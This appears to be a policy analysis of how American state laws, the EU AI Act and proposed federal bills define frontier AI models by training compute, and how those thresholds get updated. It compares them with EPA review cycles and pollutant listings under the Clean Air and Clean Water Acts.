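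No known model had reached 10^26 operations in October 2023, so the figure was roughly a guess at where the next generation would begin. It is still used, although the order has been revoked. Legislators put it into California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and then into the New York and Illinois laws. The figure was a stopgap for one federal reporting program, but it became the usual American definition of a frontier model before any agency had settled on its own test.

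### Three designs for SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) had three coverage definitions in seven months. As introduced in February 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any model likely to match them on common benchmarks. Which benchmarks counted would depend on industry practice and standards bodies. The bill also covered models that scored lower on one benchmark but had similar general ability.

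By May the second test was instead whether a developer had used enough compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. No agency would have had to update this threshold, because it would have fallen automatically as training became more efficient. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the effective threshold would have been 10^25 operations in 2025 and 10^24 in 2026.

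The test would have been hard to apply because developers needed to know how well a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would perform, and no model known from that year had used that much compute. Developers, and eventually courts, would have had to compare real models with a hypothetical one, and the comparison would have become harder every year as the benchmarks of 2024 went out of use.

The early drafts also had a way to correct the definition one model at a time. A developer could exempt a model from most of the duties if it could reasonably rule out that the model had hazardous capabilities. The April print of the bill called this a "positive safety determination", and a later California Legislature draft called it a "limited duty exemption". It would have reduced over-inclusion without changing the numerical threshold, but it relied on companies to judge their own models. It also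 did nothing about under-inclusion, since no developer would use it to bring itself under the law. The California Legislature dropped the exemption from its last drafts.

The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 had an agency revise its compute thresholds. Until the start of 2027, it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would set both compute figures by regulation and revise them every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models likely to cause critical harm, along with thresholds in federal law and the views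 of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. If it missed the 2027 deadline, the old figures stayed in force until it adopted a regulation.

The agency could change the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which limited its power to extend the law to more models. Apart from an annual adjustment for inflation, only future legislation could alter the $100 million figure, as a California Assembly analysis stressed in the bill's defense. If a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 cost about $14 million. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model would still have needed about 7 × 10^25 operations to exceed $100 million. The agency could raise the compute threshold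 as far as it liked, but lowering it would have had little effect, and even less as computing got cheaper.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The agency's rulemaking power would have partly met that need, but it couldn't have addressed the danger from smaller models, because the cost floor put them out of the agency's reach.

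### The power that California took out of SB 53

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required California's Attorney General to adopt a new definition of who the law covered by January 1, 2027, and to update it every year. According to a California Assembly analysis from that month, the initial definition covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. As in SB 1047, the initial definition would have stayed in force until the new one was ready.

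This power was broader than the one in SB 1047, because the Attorney General could replace the metric as well as the number. The analysis mentions model capabilities and a developer's financial resources as possible alternatives to compute. That followed the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the bill was meant to implement.

The bill also restricted the power by limiting the definition to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the legislature with a proposal for managing that risk. But the Attorney General couldn't cover those developers until the legislature passed another law.

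So the legislature would have made the political choice between covering the leading developers and covering any developer whose models pass a fixed level of danger, and left an official to identify the leaders. That division of labor is sensible, but the committee's explanation of the power fits it less well. The committee's analysis justifies the power partly by efficiency gains, yet the Attorney General could not have covered a small company that used those gains to build a dangerous model.

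By September the legislature had removed the power as a concession to the bill's opponents. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the September version, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. The legislature also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties to $500 million, from the $100 million a committee had added in July.

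The July version required an official to act every year. In the final version, the Department of Technology instead sends the legislature annual recommendations in place of the regulation, and the legislature doesn't have to act on them. The legislature must also understand a technical subject well enough to legislate on it directly. The July analysis mistakenly described the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, rather than 10^26 operations in total.

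### What the Department of Technology has to weigh

SB 53's updating clause is now section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions. Each has a stated aim:

- "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of those models who are at the frontier themselves.
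- "Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must align with a federal definition if one exists and suits the purposes of the California law. It must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The remaining factors are how early and how easily a developer can tell whether it is covered, and how well outsiders can verify the result.

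The last three factors favor compute over most alternatives on early notice, and favor audited spending or revenue on verification. They hardly help the department decide whether to raise or lower the 10^26 threshold. Under the clause, the department is supposed to reflect technological developments and scientific literature, but it need not estimate how much compute a dangerous model needs. Since all three aims refer to the frontier, a department that follows the text closely would probably recommend a higher threshold as training runs grow.

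The July version listed almost the same five factors. The main addition since then is the instruction to align with federal law. The list does not include other states' laws, although New York and Illinois have used California's statute as a model.

To prepare its first report, the California Department of Technology posted a form with a box for each of the three definitions and accepted comments until June 1, 2026. It planned to publish the responses with respondents' names and asked them not to include confidential or proprietary information. The process is open, but the evidence the department most needs, such as how much compute unreleased models used, is usually confidential, so developers can use the form to give their views on the definitions but little of the data behind them.

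Revision under the clause is also slow. If the legislature adopts a recommendation during 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI reports, they would become about thirteen times as large in that time. The legislature could shorten the delay by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

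In August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed the due date of January 1, 2027 and no filing. The state has meanwhile separately reviewed its AI safety laws. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) led to a November report from the Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The summary does not mention changing the compute threshold.

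It does call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would mean that the threshold determines only which companies have additional duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's risk management for years.

### The EU's presumption and delegated acts

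The EU AI Act and the American laws use their compute figures differently. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls under the strictest rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", and Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, meaning no large-scale risk to the EU's public or market. If the Commission rejects the argument, the strictest rules apply.

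The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the estimated cost and energy use of training, benchmark results, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The Commission can also consider how many people use the model, and it presumes a large effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users have access. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to this flexibility when they advised California.

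DeepSeek's R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 on some tests, though it was trained with less than half the compute set by the EU's threshold. The Commission could designate such a model based on its benchmark results without lowering the threshold for all models. California has no equivalent power, so a model like R1 stays outside SB 53 unless the legislature rewrites the definition. Designation takes a lot of work because officials have to find each model, assess it and defend the decision. It works for a few exceptions but would become impractical if most dangerous models fell below the threshold.

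Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when technological developments make this necessary. It also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, and the Commission can separately update the criteria in Annex XIII. Unlike the agency in SB 1047, the Commission can therefore add new measures as well as change the existing threshold.

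Article 97 limits this power. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Under the EU's treaties, delegated acts can change only the non-essential elements of a law, so the Commission could not use one to abolish the category of high-impact models or to create new duties for their developers.

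A tighter limit in practice is that the Act sets no date for reviewing the compute threshold. As adopted, it requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices once a year. For the threshold, the Commission acts "when necessary", and it decides for itself when that is. The figure was still 10^25 in August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. During that time the Commission issued detailed guidelines on how to count compute, but the law did not require it to say whether 10^25 was still right.

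### New York, Illinois and other states

New York's RAISE Act first used its own definition, then moved toward California's. The bill that passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and distilled models that cost at least $5 million. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 dropped both cost tests and followed California's approach, which defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has more than $500 million in revenue. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law.

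New York's legislature rewrote a coverage definition within about three months, much faster than most agencies write a rule. But the governor and legislative leaders had agreed on the change before the law was signed, and the companies affected wanted it. A change that brings in new companies would have neither that prior agreement nor the support of the companies affected.

Illinois used the same 10^26 threshold in SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that departs from California's approach by not using compute to define coverage. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The article argues that states should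 keep their definitions aligned by following the same national and international standards, so that developers don't need a different plan for each state.

Shared definitions make compliance cheaper, but any mistake in them spreads to every state that copies them, and the 10^26 figure began as a placeholder. If California changes its figure, New York's and Illinois's stay the same until someone changes them too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope may look minor but have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

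### The bills in Congress

A federal statute could settle the matter for all the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* discusses one candidate, a draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed another, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

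Obernolte said the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, and Franklin spoke of a "handful of companies". They want the law to keep covering only the leaders, but a fixed compute threshold would cover more and more models over time. If the duties depend on a developer's size, the size test might still keep the number of covered companies small, but Congress would have to keep that test current as well.

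A federal definition would matter in California even if Congress left the state laws in force, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align with it where possible. The department could then recommend the federal number even if Congress had not kept it up to date.

A draft bill attributed to Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25, the EU's figure. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in November 2026 "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. A lower threshold makes the charge somewhat plausible, since it would cover developers a generation behind Anthropic, for whom the fixed costs of compliance are a bigger burden.

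The objection that a lower threshold would protect Anthropic from competition depends on which duties start at that threshold. Requiring companies that train models with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to publish a short report would give Anthropic little protection, but requiring them to pay for audits and host government evaluators would give it a good deal more. A law with two tiers can apply the lighter duties at the lower threshold and the heavier ones at the higher, though legislators then have two thresholds to update.

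### California's ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the first concrete proposal to change SB 53's compute threshold, 25 days before the Department of Technology's report was due. The bill is AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act (ASSURE Act). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that it would lower the threshold to 10^25.

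AB 1 would also change the test for the strictest duties. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would replace SB 53's revenue test, which does not cover well-funded startups without sales. Large developers would have to accept state-assigned evaluators inside the company.

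If AB 1 passes in 2027 and takes effect in January 2028, California's threshold will fall tenfold after two years at 10^26. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in two years, so the cut would roughly restore the capability level that SB 53 covered when it took effect. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, restoring that level would take a hundredfold cut.

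That calculation assumes the law aims to cover models above a fixed level of danger, but Bauer-Kahan's page describes it as applying to companies that train the most advanced models. A fixed threshold won't match that description for long, because Kumar and Manning forecast that more than a hundred models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, most of them not among the most advanced. The spending test singles out the leading companies only slightly better, since Anthropic's computing bill alone was running at about four hundred times the proposed figure in the third quarter of 2026.

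Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1. He rejects the regulatory capture argument because the meaningful restrictions would apply only to frontier companies and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Attorney General Rob Bonta also supports the bill. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, his office could have started work on a new definition without waiting for a bill.

Another bill introduced the same day, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would delegate far more than that draft did. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to AI research and development, and might limit how fast capabilities advance. According to Mowshowitz, the government would decide how those limits change over time. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the Office of Emergency Services could also restrict the release of frontier models.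 In 2025, by contrast, California's legislators would not let an official adjust even who had to publish a safety plan. The legislature will take up both bills in the session that begins on January 4, 2027.

### The updating clauses compared

| Law or draft | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Schedule | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce, including the metric | Regularly, with no set interval | 10^26 stays |
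| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26, or enough to match such a model of 2024 | Moves without a decision | Continuous | The second test covers cheaper models each year |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | 10^26, plus a $100 million cost floor | Government Operations Agency, compute only | By January 2027, then yearly | Old figures stay |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 10^26 | Attorney General, including the metric, but only for well-resourced developers at the frontier | By January 2027, then yearly | 10^26 stays |
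| SB 53, as enacted | 10^26 | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Advice by January 2027, then yearly | 10^26 stays |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary | 10^25 stays, but the Commission can designate single models |

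## How environmental statutes delegate standards and schedule their revision

Most of these clauses are too new for anyone to have used them. American environmental statutes contain the same parts, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has worked under them for decades. Congress usually writes a goal and a timetable into the statute and leaves the numbers to the agency. The timetable sets how often the agency must reconsider each standard, which is called the review cycle. The agency's duties after a review often depend on two or three words in the statute about when to revise.

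### Limits on common air pollutants

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act governs the national limits on common pollutants such as soot and ozone. Its text in the U.S. Code requires a limit meant to protect health to be "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Congress left the figures to the EPA Administrator, who chooses them based on a scientific assessment of each pollutant's effects and may not weigh the cost of compliance. The Supreme Court established the rule against weighing cost for new limits in 2001, and a federal appeals court applied it to revisions in June 2026, as Vargas explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (2026).

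The 1970 Act let the EPA revise these limits but set no date for doing so. The Commission is in roughly the same position today with the EU's compute threshold. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to "complete a thorough review" of every limit, and the science behind it, every five years. It also allowed the agency to act earlier or more often.

A dispute over the EPA's limit on fine particles tested whether an early revision needs as thorough a review as a regular one. In December 2020 the EPA finished a regular review and kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air. In June 2021, under a new administration, it announced that it would reconsider the limit because of newer studies. It wrote a supplement on selected recent studies instead of reassessing all the science, and in March 2024 it lowered the limit to 9 micrograms. Industry groups and several states sued. After another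 change of administration, the EPA asked the court to strike down the rule.

In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to require a full review for an early revision. The judges pointed out that Congress had put the word "thorough" in one sentence of the statute and left it out of the next. They added that requiring a full review every time would keep the agency from responding promptly to new science.

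Even so, the early revision took 33 months from announcement to final rule. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would grow more than eightyfold in that time. An AI regulator with the same power would also need a much faster procedure.

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act is the closest environmental counterpart to keeping a threshold at the point where danger begins. If research finds harm at lower concentrations, the agency must lower the limit, even if there is no cheaper way to comply. The goal of protecting public health determines which way the limit should move. The AI Act gives the Commission no such clear direction for its compute threshold.

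### Standards that follow the technology

Many other environmental limits are technology-based standards, which require what available technology can achieve instead of aiming at a given level of harm. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA lists the types of plant that contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, then sets limits for new plants of each type. The limits reflect the "best system of emission reduction" that the EPA considers adequately demonstrated, taking cost into account. The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "if appropriate", considering the reductions that plants have achieved in practice.

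In 1990, Congress lengthened the review interval from four years to eight. Congress also let the agency skip a review if readily available information about how well a standard works shows that a review is not appropriate. An AI statute with a short review cycle might need a similar exception, since the regulator could otherwise spend its time reviewing definitions that nobody thinks are wrong.

A revised standard under section 111 applies only to plants whose owners begin building or modifying them after the EPA proposes it. An AI law could protect developers in the same way. If a regulator lowered a compute threshold, the old threshold would still apply to models already in training, and a company could rely on its lawyers' earlier advice about whether the law would cover its model when it committed money to the training run.

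Section 112 sets out a separate scheme for toxic pollutants, which the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) describes in two stages. The agency first writes a technology-based standard for each industry, with a minimum based on the best-performing plants. Within eight years, it must check whether the remaining risk to health is acceptable and tighten the standard if it isn't. Section 112(d)(6) also requires the agency to review the technology at least every eight years and revise the standard "as necessary", taking into account "developments in practices, processes, and control technologies".

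The Clean Water Act has three overlapping timetables for reviewing and revising discharge standards. The EPA writes national technology-based guidelines for what each industry may discharge, and state or federal officials turn them into permits that last no more than five years. Section 304(b), from 1972, requires the agency to revise the guidelines at least annually, if appropriate. Section 301(d) requires a review of the resulting discharge limits at least every five years. In 1987 Congress added section 304(m), which requires the EPA to publish a plan every two years, after taking public comment, with a schedule for reviewing and revising the guidelines.

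The section 304(m) plan must also name industries that discharge toxic and certain other pollutants but have no guidelines yet, and the agency then has three years to write them. This is a much closer model for updating a coverage definition than the other review provisions, because it requires the agency to look for polluters it has missed, while the others mostly require it to review standards it has already written. An AI statute could similarly require a regulator to regularly publish a list of models that fall below the threshold but seem as dangerous as those above it, with a date for deciding what to do about them.

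| Provision | What it governs | Interval | Wording on revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 109 | Common pollutants in outdoor air | 5 years | "as may be appropriate" |
| Clean Air Act, section 111 | Emissions from new plants | 8 years | "if appropriate" |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(d)(6) | Toxic air pollutants | 8 years | "as necessary" |
| Clean Water Act, section 304(b) | Discharge guidelines | 1 year | "if appropriate" |
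| Clean Water Act, section 301(d) | Discharge limits | 5 years | "if appropriate" |
| Clean Water Act, section 304(m) | Plan for the guidelines | 2 years | Schedule for revisions and for missing guidelines |

### Reviewing a standard and revising it

A duty to review a standard does not require the EPA to revise it. The agency complies if it examines the standard by the statutory date and gives good reasons for keeping it, but it breaks the law if it never examines the standard, even if the standard is still a good one. A court can therefore order the agency to finish a review more easily than it can order a particular result. People can still challenge a decision to keep a standard, as several groups did when the EPA kept the fine-particle limit in 2020.

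The word "appropriate" gives an agency flexibility, according to a 2024 Supreme Court decision that the D.C. Circuit cited. The phrase "from time to time" also gives the agency discretion over when to act, as a different appeals court read it in a 2025 Clean Water Act case.

In practice, the EPA has treated "as necessary" as a weighing of costs and benefits, though the phrase sounds stricter. In 2006 it decided that further controls on one industry weren't necessary because they would cost a great deal and reduce emissions very little. In its 2026 proposal, the EPA explained that it accepts a higher cost per ton for extremely dangerous pollutants. Two administrations could reach opposite but defensible conclusions from the same words and data.

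That discretion has limits. In *Louisiana Environmental Action v. EPA*, a 2020 case about pulp mills, the D.C. Circuit ruled that if the standard for an industry omits limits that the Act requires on the industry's toxic pollutants, the agency must add them during the eight-year review. A missing limit makes a revision necessary, whatever the agency thinks of the cost.

A review date for the EU's compute threshold would help even if the AI Act still let the Commission judge whether the figure needed to change. The Commission would have to publish a decision on the figure and its reasons, and anyone who disagreed could respond to those reasons.

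### Scientific advisers and compulsory data

Congress required the EPA Administrator to appoint an independent committee of seven to advise on the section 109 limits. Its members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state air pollution agencies. The committee must review every limit on its own five-year schedule, with recommendations due about a year before the agency's decision. The Administrator can reject the recommendations but must explain any important departure from them.

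In the review that ended in 2020, the committee could not agree on the standard for fine particles, and the Administrator sided with the members who wanted to keep it at 12 micrograms. In the next review, all the members thought 12 was too high. A majority recommended between 8 and 10, a minority between 10 and 11, and the Administrator chose 9. A new Administrator had dismissed the earlier members in March 2021 and appointed a new committee, so the change in advice wasn't purely a response to new studies. The advice still made it harder to keep 12 in 2024, because the Administrator would have had to explain in public why every adviser was wrong.

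SB 53 does not require anyone who ignores the Department of Technology's yearly advice to explain why. If California later gives an agency power over the threshold, it could easily require the agency to respond to that advice as well.

An agency also needs facts that only companies have. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA require companies to keep records, install monitors, measure their emissions and answer questions. Companies can claim trade-secret protection for much of what they hand over, but not for emissions data. The Clean Water Act gives the EPA a similar power over discharges.

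The scheme depends on emissions data, so Congress didn't let companies keep the data secret. Training compute plays a comparable role under frontier AI laws. A statute could require companies to report it to the regulator, including for unreleased models, while protecting details of their methods.

### The EU's reference documents

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 gives companies a formal role in developing the standards they must meet. For each industry, a European Commission office in Seville convenes a working group of representatives from member states, companies and environmental organizations. The group collects data from operating plants and drafts a reference document on the "best available techniques", the most effective methods that are economically and technically viable in that industry. The document's conclusions give the range of emissions that plants using those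 techniques achieve.

The group seeks consensus and records any disagreements that remain. The Commission then submits the conclusions to a committee of member states and adopts them as a legally binding decision. National authorities have four years to reconsider the affected plants' permits, update them where necessary and make sure the plants comply. A permit must normally keep emissions within the range. Authorities can allow exceptions if a plant's location or technical features would make the costs disproportionate to the benefits.

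The schedule for updating the documents is less binding because it is set out in the directive's preamble, which doesn't create a duty that someone could easily enforce in court. The preamble states that the Commission should aim to update each document within eight years. American law is firmer than the EU directive about when an agency must review a standard, but less firm about what happens to existing plants once a new standard appears.

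Before the directive's 2024 revision, an authority could set a permit limit at the loosest end of a range. Authorities must now set the strictest limits that the particular plant can achieve with the best available techniques. Member states had until July 2026 to put most of the changes into national law. The revision also extended the directive to battery factories, metal mines and more pig and poultry farms. Parliament and the Council made those additions themselves and left the technical detail to the working groups.

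A similar process could produce good evidence for AI, since developers know far more than regulators about how they train their models. It is less suited to choosing a coverage threshold. Companies that will be covered anyway may compromise on testing methods, but a company just below the threshold has a strong reason to hold out for the number that excludes it.

### Ethylene oxide, from 1994 to 2026

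The rule for commercial sterilizers shows how one of these schemes has worked over three decades. These plants use ethylene oxide gas to sterilize products that heat or moisture would damage. The EPA (2026) states that the gas sterilizes half of all medical devices in the US, or 20 billion a year. It causes cancer, and some of it escapes from the plants.

The EPA issued the first standard on December 6, 1994. It limited emissions from the sterilization chambers, from the rooms where treated products give off leftover gas, and from the exhaust that draws gas out of a chamber after workers open its door. After explosions at several plants in the late 1990s, the agency could not be sure the exhaust controls were safe, so it withdrew the exhaust limits in November 2001, outside any scheduled review.

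The eight-year risk and technology reviews were due in December 2002. The EPA completed both on April 7, 2006, and left the standards unchanged. It found the remaining cancer risk acceptable, using a California estimate because its own new assessment wasn't ready. Some commenters wanted the agency to allow for future changes, such as new homes near the plants. The EPA replied that it could revisit any rule if there was enough evidence.

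The next technology review was due in April 2014, eight years after that decision, and the agency missed the date. It finished the new cancer assessment in December 2016. According to the EPA's *Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Sterilization Facilities*, formal work on a new rule began on December 12, 2019, with an early request for public comment. The agency sent companies a questionnaire the same month. It then published notices of a proposed wider survey in May 2020 and May 2021, because federal law requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more parties the same questions.

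In 2022 several environmental groups brought a deadline suit, which asks a court to order an agency to take an action that a statute required by a set date. The EPA settled by agreeing to sign a final rule by March 1, 2024. It published its proposal on April 13, 2023, and the final rule on April 5, 2024, two days short of ten years after the review was due.

Preparing the proposal took three years and four months, much of it spent collecting information about the industry. The final rule followed less than a year later, so shortening the public comment period would have saved little time. A regulator that received the relevant data every year could propose a rule much sooner.

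The 2024 rule required the plants that use the most ethylene oxide to remove 99.99 percent of it from their chamber vents. It also restored limits on the chamber exhaust and for the first time covered gas that escapes into the air inside the plants. The EPA expected the rule to cut emissions by more than 90 percent.

Some of the strictest limits came from a second risk review, which used the 2016 cancer assessment. Congress had required only one risk review, but the EPA argued in 2024 that nothing prevented it from doing another. The technology review was a poor substitute because the developments it must consider are in pollution control, not cancer research. AI legislators could create the same problem by ordering a regulator to follow the growth of training runs. The regulator might then have no clear power to respond when distillation or better algorithms make small models dangerous.

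The industry's trade association and a coalition of environmental groups challenged the rule in June 2024. The court put their cases on hold after the EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule. On July 17, 2025, President Trump exempted 40 of the roughly 90 sterilization plants from the rule for two years beyond its compliance dates. Four nonprofit organizations sued over the exemptions in January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump*.

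On March 17, 2026, the EPA proposed to rescind the risk-based limits and keep most of those from the technology review. The proposal would also let plants replace continuous emission monitors with annual tests and checks on how their equipment is running. Its grounds, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), are that the agency had no authority to conduct a second risk review and that it should not have relied on the 2016 assessment.

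On the science, the EPA cites its own 2019 memorandum, in which it calculated that other reasonable statistical choices could have made the estimated cancer risk up to five times lower. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary much more than that, so a regulator that had to defend one could expect a longer dispute.

The EPA now infers that it can't do a second risk review because Congress, in two neighboring provisions, ordered technology reviews at least every eight years but described only one risk review. The judges in the fine-particle case also relied on what a statute left out, but their reading gave the agency more freedom. Unlike the risk-review provision, section 109 expressly allows early revisions. Legislators who want an AI regulator to be free to act between scheduled reviews, or to consider new kinds of evidence, would do well to say so in the statute.

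In June 2026 the EPA still listed the rescission as a proposal. Under the president's proclamation, the exempted plants have to meet only the limits that applied before the 2024 rule.

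## How environmental law decides whom and what it covers

The EPA has revised its ethylene oxide rules several times, but the gas has been on the Clean Air Act's list of hazardous air pollutants since Congress wrote the list in 1990. The Act's controls on toxic emissions apply only to substances on that list, and other provisions use tonnage thresholds to determine which facilities need permits. These lists and thresholds are the closest environmental counterparts to an AI law's coverage definition, and they have changed much less often than the emission limits. Coverage has been less stable where it depends on an agency's finding or a vague phrase.

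### Lists of pollutants

The EPA sets national limits for six common air pollutants. It last added one, lead, in 1976. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to list pollutants that endanger public health and come from many different sources. The EPA agreed that lead met both conditions, but it preferred to reduce the lead in gasoline and argued that the Act let it choose whether to list lead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and a federal court ordered the EPA to list it.

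No pollutant has joined the list in the fifty years since, but the EPA has changed what one entry covers in practice. *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw 2019) explains that scientists did not widely recognize the harm from fine particles until the 1990s, after Congress's last major amendments to the Act. Because "particulate matter" was already on the list, the agency could set a separate limit for fine particles without a new listing. It did so in 1997 and has since tightened the annual limit twice. An AI statute could similarly name a broad category, such as general-purpose models that could help cause a catastrophe, and let an agency choose how to measure it.

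By 1990 the EPA had listed only eight hazardous pollutants in twenty years, so Congress wrote a new list of nearly 190 into the statute. The EPA's history of that list shows four deletions between 1996 and 2005 and one addition, in January 2022. The addition was 1-bromopropane, which companies use to remove grease from metal and to make adhesives. EPA (2021) called it the first substance the agency had ever added to the list.

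The addition took at least four years. New York State's environmental agency and the Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance had petitioned the EPA to list the substance. The EPA published draft reasons for agreeing in 2017, granted the petitions in June 2020, and added the substance 18 months later. The alliance is a trade group for makers of competing solvents. Several of those solvents were already on the list, so its members stood to gain if the same rules applied to the new substance. Large AI developers would have a similar incentive to report smaller competitors to a regulator. Their information could still be useful, since they know the technology and have a reason to look into what their competitors are doing.

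Even after the listing, it was unclear what users of 1-bromopropane had to do. The EPA thought that some existing emission standards might apply to a new pollutant immediately, and an industry group replied that this would violate the statute. Environmental groups argued that the plants had had plenty of time to prepare. E&E News reported that, according to the EPA, the statute set no date for the rules that would follow. Congress had let the agency extend coverage but had not specified when the duties of newly covered companies would begin. An AI statute should specify this in advance, because a developer that becomes covered halfway through a training run needs to know at once which rules apply to the rest of it.

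The EPA has added nothing to the list since. In August 2024 North Carolina, New Jersey and New Mexico asked it to add four PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Multi-State Petition to EPA Seeks Listing of Four PFAS Compounds*. The agency has 18 months to answer a petition, and by March 2026 states were complaining that the time had run out, according to National Law Review's *PFAS Air Emissions Back on EPA’s Radar* (2026). Members of the 2025–26 Congress introduced bills to add substances directly, the Congressional Research Service notes. In December 2025 the EPA proposed removing a compound at the request of its maker, Dow, and making later removals easier, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed Streamlining the Process for Delisting Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2025).

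Deletions of substances outnumber additions four to one, even though adding a substance should be easier. A petitioner who wants an addition has to show that a substance may reasonably be expected to cause harm, while one who wants a deletion needs enough data to show that it may not. Buzbee (2010), in *Clean Air Act Dynamism and Disappointments*, offers a general explanation for this kind of result. A company facing high regulatory costs has good reason to take part in the process, whereas each citizen who would benefit bears only a small share of the harm and usually stays out. Buzbee adds that officials and industry put effort into the first version of a rule and resist reopening it, and even public interest groups neglect old choices because they are busy with newer problems.

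Those pressures affect emission limits as well as lists, but most limits have a review date that outsiders can enforce in court. The Act only requires the EPA to review the hazardous pollutant list "periodically". That difference in wording probably explains much of why the limits have changed more often than the list. SB 53 avoids that mistake by requiring an annual review, but the EU AI Act doesn't avoid it.

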